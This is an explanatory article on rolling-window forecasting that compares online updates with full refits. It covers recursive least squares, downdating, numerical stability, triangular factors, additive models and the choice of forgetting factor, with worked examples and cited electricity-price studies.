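# Online updating versus full refitting in rolling-window forecasting

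## What a rolling-window forecast does and what refitting costs

Rolling-window forecasting produces successive forecasts from a model that is updated as new data arrive. The forecaster estimates the model on a fixed number of the most recent observations, forecasts the next value, waits for the outcome, then moves the window forward one step and starts again. Electricity traders forecast the next day's prices this way before each daily auction. Vollmer, Glampson and colleagues (2020), in *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting*, did the same for daily arrivals at two London emergency departments.

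Estimating a model, or fitting it, means choosing the numbers inside it (its parameters) so that it matches past data as closely as possible. A full refit does this from scratch at each step, using all the data in the window and ignoring the previous estimate. An online update instead computes the new estimate from the newest observation, the previous estimate and a stored summary of past data. It usually takes far less computing, and sometimes it gives exactly the same estimate as a full refit.

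### The loop

El Mahtout and Ziel (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Electricity Price Forecasting*. The forecaster fits a model on days 1 to D and forecasts day D+1. Once the outcome for day D+1 is known, the forecaster fits the model on days 2 to D+1, forecasts day D+2, and continues this way to the end of the data. Running this loop on historical data, using only the data available at each step, is called back-testing. In live use, the loop is the same but advances one step per day.

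A rolling-window forecast can use a five-day window and one of the simplest models, which predicts that tomorrow's value will equal the window's average. If the first five values are 48, 54, 46, 52 and 50, their average is 50, so the forecast for day 6 is 50. Day 6 turns out to be 58. The window then drops the 48 and adds the 58, which raises the average, and so the forecast for day 7, to 52.

The expanding window and the fixed window are alternatives to the rolling window. With an expanding window, the forecaster keeps day 1 in the sample, so the sample grows at each step. With a fixed window, the forecaster estimates the parameters once, on the initial sample, and uses them throughout. Econometricians often call the expanding window "recursive", as in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) and *Tests of forecast accuracy and forecast encompassing*, a tutorial from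 the maker of the statistics package Stata. The term can be confusing because "recursive least squares" is an updating method, while a "recursive forecast" in this literature may well come from refitting from scratch every time.

The economists Clark and McCracken treat the choice between expanding and rolling windows as a trade-off between bias and variance. Keeping old data reduces variance by averaging out noise, but it adds bias if those data no longer describe the present. According to *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022), a rolling window can follow slow drift in the parameters by discarding old data, without anyone having to identify when the change happened.

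Most practitioners favour the expanding window, especially for short series, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting. Electricity price forecasters tend to prefer the rolling window, though it may not always be the better choice. Hirsch (2025), in *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, found that an expanding window gave better forecasts of German electricity prices than a rolling one.

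### Refit, update or keep

After each outcome the forecaster can refit, update, or keep the old parameters. In the five-day example the choices look like this.

| Choice after day 6 | Calculation | Forecast for day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on the rolling window | average of days 2–6 | 52.0 |
| Update the rolling average | 50 + (58 − 48) / 5 | 52.0 |
| Refit on the expanding window | average of days 1–6 | 51.3 |
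| Update with forgetting factor φ = 0.8 | average of days 1–6 with weight 1 on day 6, 0.8 on day 5, 0.64 on day 4 and so on | 52.2 |
| Keep the old estimate | 50 | 50.0 |

The first two rows agree because the update is exact, meaning that it gives the same result as a full refit on the same data with the same weights, apart from rounding. The forecaster can remove the 48 from the average only if it is still stored, so an exact update of a rolling window requires storing the whole window. With a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of all past data at each step, the forecaster needs only two running totals, the weighted sum and the sum of the weights. Hirsch, Berrisch and Ziel (2024), in *Online Distributional Regression*, work in what they call a strict online setting, where the forecaster can discard each observation after the update. Not having to store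 past observations is one reason so many updating schemes gradually reduce the weight of old data instead of dropping it from a window.

A forecast can change while the parameters stay the same, because the model receives new inputs. If the model were "10 plus 0.8 times yesterday's value", the forecast would move to 56.4 after a day at 58, even with both parameters frozen. The forecast in the example repeats because that model contains only an average.

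For many models no exact update exists. Hirsch and two colleagues, for example, use a model that predicts a whole distribution, with one equation for the expected price and another for how uncertain that price is. When they fit the first equation, each past day's weight depends on the second. With a normal distribution, a day with estimated variance σ² gets weight 1/σ². A refit re-estimates the variance of every day in the sample and reweights them all. An update keeps each past day's original weight (faded by forgetting) and computes a new weight only for the newest day, so its result only approximates the refit's. Hirsch and colleagues note that updating and refitting give equivalent results for ordinary least squares and for the lasso (a regression that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero).

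In most of this literature, "online" means updating with the newest observation, but Vollmer and colleagues use it differently. Their "batch" method refits every model daily, while their "online" method refits, then holds the parameters fixed for 1, 7, 30, 60, 365 or 730 days before refitting again. In the terms used here, their "online" method is refitting plus keeping, with no updating, and at a period of one day it is also a daily refit. El Mahtout and Ziel speak of "partial" online learning because at each step they train their neural network further on a short window of recent days, starting from the previous weights. "Batch" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a refit on all the data or a few new observations that enter an update together.

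### Where the computing time goes

Two successive rolling windows of length D share D − 1 observations. If the window is 730 days long and the back-test covers 730 forecasts, refitting processes 730 × 730 = 532,900 rows. Only 1,459 of these rows are distinct, so nearly all of the processing is repeated. With an expanding window, the total is about 800,000 rows.

The time refitting takes may not matter much in live use. The German day-ahead auction closes at noon, and a trader wants to use the latest wind, solar and demand forecasts and still bid on time, but the model needs only one fit a day. The slowest model in Hirsch's study, a joint model of all 24 hourly prices, took about 41 minutes to fit once on a laptop, which is manageable if the trader starts early enough. Refitting is a greater burden when forecasts are needed every few minutes or for very many series. Zanotti (2025), in *On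 the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, worked with more than 28,000 daily sales series from Walmart, and points out that training accounts for most of the cost of producing forecasts and that firms often rent the computers by the hour.

Refitting is most burdensome in back-tests. Hirsch's test period was 1,831 days long. At 41 minutes a day, refitting the slowest model every day would take about 52 days of computing, whereas the whole study with updates took 2.6 hours, including the initial fit. The 52 days is a crude extrapolation because nobody ran the refits, and starting each one from the previous solution (a warm start) would probably be faster. Hirsch did try repeated refitting with a quicker model on a shorter test period. Refitting every seven days took more than ten hours, and Hirsch left out the daily version.

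Refitting can take hours even when each fit takes only seconds, because a back-test can require thousands of fits. Hirsch and colleagues back-tested 534 days with a separate model for each hour of the day, which makes 12,816 fits per back-test. With daily refits on an expanding window, the full back-test took 5.6 minutes for the simplest model and 552 minutes for the most elaborate, which averaged 2.6 seconds per fit.

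A back-test is seldom run only once. The forecaster must choose hyperparameters before fitting, such as the window length, the penalty in a lasso or the learning rate of a neural network, and the sound way to choose them is to back-test each candidate. El Mahtout and Ziel tried 500 hyperparameter combinations for each of seven kinds of model, with daily recalibration over a two-year validation period. That required 365,000 rounds of training for each kind of model, or about 2.6 million for each market they studied.

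They could do this because each round was a short update. One of their benchmarks, a deep neural network refitted daily from scratch, took about four and a half hours for a single pass through two years of German prices, so five hundred passes would take three months. The usual procedure for that benchmark saves time by training the network only once for each candidate set of settings. The forecaster therefore chooses settings using a network that is never refitted, then applies them to one that is refitted every day.

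Hirsch also considers people's time, since an analyst usually has to fit many bad models before finding a good one. I think this matters more than the noon deadline. At least for daily forecasts, the strongest case for updating is that it lets analysts test ideas they would otherwise have to skip.

### Why an updated forecast can differ from a refitted one

The two forecasts can disagree for four reasons: different weights on past data, approximation in the update, stale hyperparameters, and different update frequencies. These need different remedies, but published comparisons often don't separate them.

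The two results in the table, 52.0 and 52.2, differ because the methods weight past days differently. The rolling window gives the last five days full weight and ignores everything earlier, while the forgetting factor gradually reduces each day's weight as it ages. A full refit with the same fading weights would also give 52.2, so a forecaster who dislikes that answer should change the weights rather than refit more often.

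An approximate online update leaves past estimates, such as last March's variance, unchanged, while a full refit recalculates them. The two methods therefore produce different estimates even when they use the same data and weighting scheme. Only an occasional refit fully corrects the difference.

Hyperparameters become outdated when the forecaster chooses them once and then updates the model for months. A refit is a natural time to choose them again. El Mahtout and Ziel choose a new penalty for the lasso benchmark every day, which improves its accuracy but lengthens its training. An update can also reselect some hyperparameters, as Hirsch and his two colleagues do with the penalty at every step. In the London hospital study, the daily method chooses new hyperparameters each day and the "online" method chooses them once per period, so a difference in accuracy between the two could come from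 old parameters or old hyperparameters.

Update frequency is the easiest reason to overlook. Parameters that change daily reflect more recent data than parameters that change weekly, however the forecaster computes them. The Hirsch study includes daily updates but no daily refits, so its like-for-like comparison starts at seven-day intervals.

### Measuring the difference

A point forecast is a single number, such as 52. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes with their probabilities, either as a full distribution or as intervals.

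The usual measures for point forecasts are the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors regardless of sign, and the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 2 and 8 give an MAE of 5 and an RMSE of 5.8.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the error of a whole predictive distribution. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then

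CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where 1{z ≥ y} is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. It is in the units of the outcome, lower is better, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number it equals the absolute error.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower is again better. A forecaster who treats an outcome as nearly impossible receives a severe penalty if it happens.

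Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. Intervals at the 80% level should contain about 80% of outcomes, but intervals can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful.

These measures can differ greatly for the same model. One of the refitted models in Hirsch and colleagues' study had an MAE of 5.0 and an RMSE of 8,584. They computed the MAE from the median of the predicted distribution and the RMSE from its mean. The refitted model's predicted mean was evidently far too extreme on some occasions, while its median stayed reasonable.

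The Diebold-Mariano test is used to judge whether one forecast's advantage over another is larger than chance would produce. It tests whether the average difference between the two forecasts' losses is zero, allowing for correlation between neighbouring periods. In Stata's example, two inflation models had mean squared errors of 0.921 and 0.904 over 55 quarters, and a test of this kind found no significant difference between them. The difference in error between updating and refitting is often about that small.

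## Updating a least-squares regression one observation at a time

Updating works best for least squares, because a short calculation gives an exact update. Gauss had the method in 1821, and Plackett rediscovered it in 1950. It is now usually called recursive least squares.

Suppose the forecaster predicts y from J regressors (input variables, such as yesterday's price or an indicator for Mondays) and puts them in a column vector x. The forecast is xᵀβ, where β holds the J coefficients. Least squares picks the β with the smallest sum of squared errors, and that β depends on the data only through two sums:

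G = Σ x xᵀ, h = Σ x y, β = G⁻¹h.

The Gram matrix G is J × J and h has J entries, however long the sample is. A new observation adds one term to each sum.

### A worked example

With one regressor and no intercept, G and h are ordinary numbers and the coefficient is h/G. For the pairs (x, y) = (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 5), G = 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 and h = 2 + 6 + 10 = 18, so the coefficient is 2. The next pair to arrive is (1, 4).

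| Step | G | h | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three pairs | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| Add (1, 4) | 10 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Then drop (1, 2) | 9 | 20 | 2.222 |
| Alternatively, add (1, 4) with φ = 0.9 and drop nothing | 9.1 | 20.2 | 2.220 |

A refit on the three most recent pairs also gives 20/9, or 2.222, so adding one pair and dropping another reproduces the rolling-window estimate exactly. The forgetting factor gives almost the same number here only by coincidence, because it weights the old pairs differently.

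### The gain and the forecast error

Dividing 22 by 10 is easy, but with 50 regressors the forecaster has to solve 50 equations at every step. The Sherman-Morrison formula avoids this. It gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a single term x xᵀ, using only the old inverse. Writing P for G⁻¹,

P_new = P − (P x xᵀ P) / (1 + xᵀ P x).

The new coefficients follow from a little algebra. Since h = Gβ and G = G_new − x xᵀ, the updated sum h + x y equals G_new β + x (y − xᵀβ). Multiplying by P_new gives

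β_new = β + k (y − xᵀβ), where k = P_new x = P x / (1 + xᵀ P x).

The bracket is the latest forecast error, and the gain, k, determines how far each coefficient moves in response. If the forecast was perfect, the coefficients do not change, although P still does because the sample is now larger. The gain is large when past data contained little information in the direction of x.

In the example, P is 1/9. The old coefficient gives a forecast of 2 and the outcome is 4, so the error is 2. The gain is (1/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 1/10, and the new coefficient is 2 + 2/10 = 2.2.

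With a forgetting factor φ, and a weight w on the newest observation, the Gram matrix becomes φG + w x xᵀ. Hirsch and colleagues give the corresponding update of the inverse:

P_new = (1/φ) [P − (w P x xᵀ P) / (φ + w xᵀ P x)].

The gain becomes w P x / (φ + w xᵀ P x), which is 1/9.1 in the example, so the coefficient moves to 2 + 2/9.1 = 2.220. Setting φ = 1 and w = 1 gives the first formula. The update is exact as long as the weights are known and past observations keep their weights. It also stays exact under forgetting, which multiplies all the old weights by the same factor.

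Neither P nor k depends on y, so a forecaster who predicts 24 hourly prices from the same regressors can compute the gain once and use it for all 24 sets of coefficients. According to *Efficient Batch and Recursive Least Squares for Matrix Parameter Estimation* (2024), this shared update reduces computation by a factor equal to the number of outcomes, compared with updating each separately. It can lose some accuracy if the forecaster knows in advance that the errors for different outcomes are strongly correlated, because it ignores that knowledge.

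### Dropping the oldest observation

Removing an observation is called downdating. The formulas are the same with some signs reversed. If x and y are now the oldest pair in the window,

P_new = P + (P x xᵀ P) / (1 − xᵀ P x),

β_new = β − [P x / (1 − xᵀ P x)] (y − xᵀβ).

After (1, 4) is added, P is 1/10 and the coefficient is 2.2. The oldest pair, (1, 2), has an error of 2 − 2.2 = −0.2. Removing that pair subtracts the error times (1/10)/(1 − 1/10) = 1/9 from the coefficient, which rises by 0.2/9 to 2.222.

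Stotsky (2025), in *Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates*, combines the addition and the removal in one step, which requires inverting only a 2 × 2 matrix. The same step can include forgetting inside the window. The oldest observation has by then faded to a weight of φᴰ, so that is the weight to subtract:

G_new = φG + x_new x_newᵀ − φᴰ x_old x_oldᵀ.

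With φ = 0.99 and a window of 1,000 observations, φᴰ is about 0.00004. Dropping the oldest observation then changes almost nothing, so the forecaster can skip the downdate and stop storing the window.

### Several observations at once

Hourly data often arrive a day at a time, giving 24 new rows together. The Woodbury formula extends Sherman-Morrison to a block of b rows. If X_b holds the new regressors, one row per observation, and y_b the outcomes, then

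P_new = P − P X_bᵀ (I + X_b P X_bᵀ)⁻¹ X_b P,

β_new = β + P_new X_bᵀ (y_b − X_b β).

This requires inverting a b × b matrix instead of a J × J one. Without forgetting, the result is the same as b single updates in a row. With forgetting, the forecaster has to choose whether to apply φ once per block or once per row, because that determines whether the first hour of the day gets less weight than the last.

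The formula saves computation only for small blocks. Inverting the Gram matrix directly takes on the order of J³ operations, as *SIFt-RLS* (2024) notes in its complexity analysis. When a block has about as many rows as there are regressors, the forecaster may as well add it to G and invert G directly.

### What an update costs

A refit spends most of its time rebuilding the Gram matrix, which takes D·J² multiplications for a window of D observations, or half that if the program uses the matrix's symmetry. Solving for the coefficients takes roughly another J³/6. An update needs about J² multiplications to compute P x and another J² to correct P. The table gives the counts for J = 50 and D = 1,000.

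| Method | Multiplications per step | With J = 50, D = 1,000 | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refit | D·J² + J³/6 | 2.5 million | 51,000 (the window) |
| Update G and h, then solve afresh | 3J² + J³/6 | 28,000 | 53,550 |
| Update the inverse, adding and dropping | 4J² | 10,000 | 53,550 |
| Update the inverse with forgetting only | 2J² | 5,000 | 2,550 |

Updating the stored inverse to add one observation and drop another takes about 250 times less arithmetic than a refit. Memory hardly matters at this size, since even the full window takes less than half a megabyte.

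Updating G and h and then solving for the coefficients again deserves more attention than it usually gets. It takes almost ninety times less arithmetic than a full refit and avoids storing the inverse, the source of most numerical problems. It is probably the sensible default for a few dozen regressors.

Measured time savings are usually smaller than these counts suggest. Rebuilding a Gram matrix is one large matrix product, which modern processors do efficiently because they can reuse each number many times once it is in fast memory. An update makes a single pass over P and spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. Other steps, such as reading the data, building the regressors and calling the routine, take the same time either way.

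On very small problems, fixed overhead can make a specialised rolling function slower than refitting. In *C/C++/Fortran Rolling Window Regressions*, an exchange on the mailing list of the statistics language R, Grothendieck (2016) timed a rolling regression with five observations and a window of four. Refitting with a fast compiled routine was three times faster than the rolling function roll_lm. Rounds (2016) replied that such a test measures mainly start-up time. The actual task involved 30-day windows over five years of hourly data, with 30 regressors, for 300 data sets, and at that scale roll_lm was much faster. Grothendieck also noticed that roll_lm returned different coefficients from two other routines, which is a good reason to compare any new updating code with a few plain refits.

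Updating can also save more time than the operation count would suggest. Christoffersen (2022), in *Computation time and features*, timed an R package that updates and downdates, using 10,000 observations, 6 regressors and a window of 50. It took about 5 milliseconds, against 367 for a loop that refitted each window, and the coefficients agreed. The package was therefore 72 times faster, while the operation count would suggest about 13 times. The loop called a general fitting function almost 10,000 times, and those calls probably took most of its time. The roll package took 59 milliseconds on the same task. Christoffersen warns that the slower alternatives do additional work. The fast package doesn't check, for instance, whether the regressors in a window are linearly dependent.

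### What goes wrong numerically

Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so every update introduces a tiny rounding error. A recursive update computes the new P from the previous one, which carries earlier errors forward, and a model updated hourly for five years goes through almost 44,000 updates. A refit avoids this carryover because it starts from the data each time.

The true P is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that xᵀ P x is above zero for every nonzero x. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye, 2026) explains how the stored version can lose both properties. Each update subtracts one matrix from another, and when the two are nearly equal, their leading digits cancel and rounding errors make up a larger share of the result. If xᵀ P x turns negative for some x, the gain can point the wrong way and move the coefficients in a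 direction that increases the forecast error. Averaging P with its transpose after each step takes little computation and restores symmetry, but not positive definiteness.

Nearly collinear regressors, such as two weather forecasts for the same city, make these problems worse. The data then provide little information about each regressor's separate effect, and some entries of P become very large. *A Note on the Stability of the Sherman-Morrison-Woodbury Formula* (2025) shows that, for small updates, the bound on the error in the new inverse grows in proportion to the size of the old inverse. *RLS Framework with Segmentation of the Forgetting Profile and Low Rank Updates* (2025) warns that recursive updates may diverge when regressors are nearly collinear.

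The usual measure of this problem is the condition number, which is 1 in the best case and infinite for a matrix with no inverse. Hashemi and Nakatsukasa (2025), in *Instability of the Sherman-Morrison formula and stabilization by iterative refinement*, found that a high condition number in the old matrix can make the result inaccurate even if the new matrix has a low one. The formula first solves the old problem, whose solution may be enormous, and then subtracts another enormous quantity to get a modest answer. With a condition number of 10¹⁰, the computed answer may exactly solve a problem whose numbers are off by one part in a million, compared with about one part in 10¹⁶ for a stable method. In forecasting, this could happen when two regressors have moved together all year and diverge for the first time in the newest observation.

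Their remedy is iterative refinement. In regression terms, the forecaster computes the error the new coefficients leave in the equations, r = h − Gβ, applies the formula again to r, and adds the result to β. This roughly doubles the computation. Refinement eventually gave a stable solution in all their experiments, though they could prove this only under extra assumptions. Their analysis also assumes accurate solutions with the old matrix. Recursive least squares starts from an inverse that has already drifted, so it could do worse. *Error bounds for the Sherman-Morrison formula and its modification with improved stability* (2026) proposes a modified formula that is much more stable.

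Removing a row (downdating) is harder than adding one because the denominator in the update can approach zero. When adding a row, the denominator is 1 + xᵀ P x, which is always at least 1. When removing one, it is 1 − xᵀ P x, which approaches zero if the row holds nearly all the information about some coefficient. For example, if a model has a public holiday indicator and Christmas Day is the only holiday in its eight-week window, the denominator is exactly zero when Christmas Day drops out, because the remaining data contain no holidays. A full refit couldn't estimate the holiday effect either. The forecaster needs a longer window, a penalty on the coefficients or a rule for removing the regressor.

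Short windows and fast forgetting make such cases more common. Under forgetting, the problem with the holiday indicator develops more gradually. With daily data and φ = 0.99, the entry of P for the holiday effect grows by about 1% a day while no holiday occurs, and after a year it is 39 times larger. The next holiday then almost entirely replaces the old estimate of the coefficient. An exponentially weighted refit would do the same, so the weights cause this, not rounding error, but the growth also leaves P badly conditioned. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) is a tutorial on methods that avoid this growth by forgetting old information only where new information replaces it.

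### Storing a triangular factor instead

A more robust approach stores an upper triangular matrix R with RᵀR = G instead of P, together with a vector f chosen so that Rβ = f. Solving for β is quick because R is triangular, so the last equation has one unknown, the one above it has two, and so on. R comes from either a Cholesky decomposition of G or a QR decomposition of the matrix of regressors X, which factors X into a matrix Q with perpendicular columns of unit length and the matrix R.

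Forming the Gram matrix G squares the condition number of X, which a QR decomposition avoids by working on X directly. If X has a condition number of 10⁶, G has one of 10¹², and most of the 16 digits of double precision are at risk.

To add an observation, the forecaster puts the new row below R and zeroes that row's entries with a series of rotations. In the one-regressor example, R = √9 = 3 and f = 18/3 = 6, and the new pair is (1, 4). The rotation turns the column (3, 1) into (√10, 0), so its coefficients are 3/√10 and 1/√10. Applying it to the outcomes gives f = (3 × 6 + 1 × 4)/√10 = 22/√10. Dividing by the new R, √10, gives a regression coefficient of 22/10 = 2.2, as before. Rotations preserve length, so they don't magnify rounding errors.

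Dropping a row means running the rotations backwards. Each diagonal entry r of the factor becomes √(r² − v²), where v is the matching entry of the departing row after the earlier rotations. In the example, √10 goes back to √(10 − 1) = 3. *Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2022) notes that the procedure breaks down unless r² is larger than v². This failure is easy to detect because the program stops at a square root it can't take, while a stored inverse can lose positive definiteness without warning. Ill-conditioned downdates are still a problem with the triangular form. *A weakly stable algorithm for general Toeplitz systems* (2010) explains that the difficulty comes from the matrix that remains after the removal, so it affects any method.

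Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye use a QR factor for rolling windows with more regressors than observations. Infinitely many coefficient vectors then fit the window perfectly, and the method returns the shortest. They prove that the updated coefficients equal those of a full fit to the same weighted window, in exact arithmetic and under conditions on how the updates change the rank of the data. Each update takes on the order of D·J operations, which is less than J² when J exceeds D. On exchange rates and electricity demand, their method was 20% to 40% faster than standard kernel methods, with similar accuracy. Forgetting should make little difference in this setting, because a model that fits every point exactly has no errors to weight.

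A periodic refit removes accumulated errors whichever form the forecaster stores. With J = 50 and D = 1,000, one refit takes as much arithmetic as 250 rolling updates, so refitting every 2,500 steps adds only about 10% to the total arithmetic. A forecaster who uses forgetting and has discarded the data can store G alongside P and periodically recompute P by inverting G.

Stotsky instead corrects P with a Newton-Schulz step, which replaces P with P + (I − PG)P. Stotsky tested it on a simplified update whose errors build up quickly because it ignores the interaction between the arriving and departing rows. With a window of 200 and no forgetting, a few corrections were enough to keep the error below a preset limit. The correction takes two full matrix products, which is more arithmetic than inverting a 50 × 50 matrix directly, but matrix products are easy to run in parallel.

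Multiplying any vector by G and then by P should return the same vector, so a different result indicates drift. This check takes 2J² multiplications, about as many as one update.

### Starting values

Recursive least squares needs starting values for P and β. The forecaster can get both from an ordinary least-squares fit to the first window, or set β = 0 and P to a large multiple of the identity matrix, in which case the starting values matter less as observations are added.

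The second option works from the first observation, before there are enough data to invert G, but it in effect adds a penalty. *Regularization-Induced Bias and Consistency in Recursive Least Squares* (2021) shows that recursive least squares started from P₀ gives exactly the same estimates as a batch fit that penalises distance from the starting coefficients, with P₀⁻¹ as the strength of the penalty. In the example, starting from P₀ = 1 has the same effect as adding an observation with x = 1 and y = 0, so the coefficient after three pairs is 18/10 = 1.8 instead of 2. With P₀ = 1,000, it is 1.9998.

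The later effect of this penalty depends on the weighting. In an expanding window, the penalty stays the same size while the data grow, so its influence shrinks. With φ = 0.99, it loses more than 99% of its strength in 500 steps. In a rolling window without forgetting, it remains because each downdate removes only an old observation. A forecaster who began with P₀ = 1 would get 20/10 = 2 after the window moved, whereas a refit gives 2.222, and running the scheme longer would not close the gap.

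Making P₀ enormous is also risky. If P starts at 10¹² and the first observation should reduce it to about 1, the update subtracts two numbers of around 10¹², which leaves only about four of the 16 digits accurate. The units also matter, because a P₀ that is large for an indicator of 0 or 1 may be far too large for demand measured in megawatts.

An initial batch fit is better for a rolling window, and a back-test nearly always has a first window of data to fit. The diagonal start suits expanding or exponentially weighted samples, preferably with regressors on a common scale.

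A forecaster who wants a ridge penalty should not rely on the starting term for it. Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye note that in exponentially weighted schemes the penalty typically becomes vanishingly small. The simplest way to keep it constant is to store G and solve (G + λI)β = h at each step.

### Additive models

The same idea works for curved relationships. A generalized additive model predicts the outcome from a sum of smooth curves, for example one for temperature and one for the time of year. Each curve is a weighted sum of perhaps 10 to 100 fixed basis functions, so the model is linear in its coefficients and least squares applies. To keep the curves from following noise, the fit minimises

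‖y − Xβ‖² + Σ λⱼ βᵀSⱼβ,

where βᵀSⱼβ measures how wiggly curve j is and λⱼ determines how heavily the fit penalises it.

Wood, Goude and Shaw (2015), in *Generalized additive models for large data sets*, developed a way to fit such models without holding all of X in memory, with the French electricity grid as their application. Wood and Goude, in *GAM for large datasets and load forecasting*, describe the steps. The program reads the data in blocks and updates R and f after each one. It also keeps γ, the part of the squared outcomes that no choice of coefficients can explain. For any β,

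‖y − Xβ‖² = ‖f − Rβ‖² + γ,

so R, f and γ contain everything the fit needs from the data. A Cholesky version that accumulates XᵀX is twice as fast but less stable.

The stored factor is also enough to choose the penalties. Generalized cross-validation picks the λⱼ that minimise ‖y − Xβ‖² / (n − tr F)², where n is the number of observations and tr F is the effective number of coefficients. F depends only on R and the penalties. The forecaster can therefore choose the penalties again after each update without going back to the old data, which removes one common reason for an updated model to perform worse than a refitted one.

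Wood and Goude fitted one model to six years of half-hourly demand on the French grid, about 105,000 observations. Earlier work had used 48 separate models, one for each half hour of the day. The first fit took under 30 minutes and each update took under two. They then forecast the following year one day at a time, updating the model as they went. The average percentage error was 1.62%, compared with 1.46% on the data used for fitting. They didn't compare these forecasts with those from a model that was never updated, so we can't tell from these figures how much the updates improved accuracy.

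At those speeds, a year of daily refits could take more than a week of computing, and a year of updates could take about 12 hours. The roughly 15-fold saving is far smaller than the difference in row counts would suggest. This is probably because the program searches for the best penalties again after every update, and that search takes the same time however few rows have arrived.

The method is available in R as the function bam.update. Wood, in *Update a strictly additive bam model for new data*, describes the result as equivalent to fitting the old and new data together. Small differences can appear if the program placed the basis functions according to the original data. The function handles only models with normally distributed errors and no transformation of the mean. It also keeps the original estimate of the correlation between successive errors, which was 0.98 for the French grid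 and can become outdated. The function only adds data, so a forecaster who wants a rolling window has to downdate the factor with other code or refit. El Mahtout and Ziel include an additive model with online learning among their benchmarks for electricity prices.

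## Choosing how quickly old observations lose weight

Replacing daily refits on a rolling window with recursive updates and a forgetting factor changes both the computation and the weights on past data. The recursive least-squares update gives the same estimates as a full refit with the same weights, so any gain or loss in accuracy comes from the change in weights.

A rolling window gives each of its N observations a weight of 1, and an expanding window does the same for every observation in the history. Exponential forgetting gives an observation that is k steps old a weight of φᵏ, which never reaches zero. No value of φ therefore reproduces a rolling window, but the forecaster can choose one that matches it in some respect.

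### Matching a forgetting factor to a window

The simplest rule matches the sum of the weights. Under forgetting, the sum is 1 + φ + φ² + … = 1/(1 − φ), and setting this equal to N gives

φ = 1 − 1/N.

Hirsch and colleagues use this convention when they describe a forgetting factor by its effective sample size.

A different rule matches the noise in the estimate. If observations have independent noise with variance σ², a plain average of N of them has variance σ²/N, while a weighted average has variance σ² Σw²/(Σw)². The weighted sample is therefore as informative as (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted observations. Under forgetting this comes to (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), and setting it equal to N gives

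φ = (N − 1)/(N + 1).

*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026), a theoretical study of fitting models to changing data, also measures a sample by its squared weights. When the weights add up to 1, their squares add up to 1/N for a window of N observations. The variance rule also matches the average age of the data. The table applies both rules to a two-year window of daily data.

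| | Rolling window, N = 730 | φ = 0.99863 (equal sum) | φ = 0.99726 (equal variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 730 | 730 | 365.5 |
| Effective sample size by variance | 730 | 1,459 | 730 |
| Average age of the data, in days | 364.5 | 729 | 364.5 |
| Share of weight on data older than the window | 0% | 37% | 14% |
| Days until a weight halves | – | 506 | 253 |

A forecaster who uses the sum rule to replace a two-year window doubles the average age of the data. If the forecasts then adapt too slowly, the forecaster could easily blame the updating. The variance rule is better for comparing an updated model with a rolling refit. Published "effective sample sizes" can differ by a factor of two for the same φ, so reporting φ itself is safest.

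Both rules hold only when the history is much longer than the memory. In their electricity study, Hirsch and colleagues tried a forgetting factor of 1 − 1/1460, which they describe as an effective sample of four years. Their first fit had only 1,631 days of data, so the weights added up to about 980 days, or 2.7 years.

### Noise and lag

A longer memory averages out more noise but is slower to reflect a change. Suppose the forecaster is estimating a mean that jumps once and then stays at its new level. The table shows how much of the jump is still missing from the estimate as new observations arrive. The rolling window has 100 observations, φ is 0.9802 by the variance rule, and the expanding window held 1,000 observations before the jump.

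| New observations since the jump | Rolling window | Forgetting | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 37% | 95% |
| 100 | 0% | 14% | 91% |
| 200 | 0% | 2% | 83% |

After a change, forgetting responds faster at first, but the rolling window finishes adjusting sooner. With the same amount of noise in both, the sum over all steps of the squared share of the change not yet reflected in the estimate is about N/3 for the rolling window and N/4 for forgetting. Forgetting therefore has about a quarter less squared error from lag.

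A mean that drifts can be treated as one that makes a small random jump at every step. Let r be the standard deviation of these jumps divided by that of the noise. Estimating the mean then raises the variance of the forecast error, measured in units of the noise variance, by roughly

1/N + r²N/4

under forgetting, with N/3 in place of N/4 for a rolling window. The first term is noise and the second is lag. With r = 0.02, the best forgetting factor has an effective sample of 100 observations and adds 2.0% to the error variance. The best rolling window has 87 observations and adds 2.3%.

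Under forgetting, using double or half the best effective sample size raises the added variance only from 2.0% to 2.5%. The forecaster can therefore choose φ from a coarse grid in which each effective sample size is about twice the last.

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, prove that exponential weights are the best possible for a mean that drifts in this way, given a long enough history. The best φ satisfies

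r = (1 − φ)/√φ.

A φ of 0.95 suits a drift of about 0.05 noise standard deviations per step, and a φ of 0.98 suits 0.02. The two-year memory in the first table (φ = 0.99726) suits a drift of 0.0027. Over a year, drift at that rate typically adds up to only 5% of the daily noise standard deviation, which seems very little for something like an electricity price.

Regressions can still need long memories because they have more coefficients to estimate. With J unrelated regressors, the noise term is roughly J/N. If only the intercept drifts, the best effective sample size grows with the square root of J, so at r = 0.02 a model with 50 coefficients needs about 700 observations, compared with 100 for a model with one. A single forgetting factor is then a compromise that discounts old data too slowly for the intercept and too quickly for the other coefficients.

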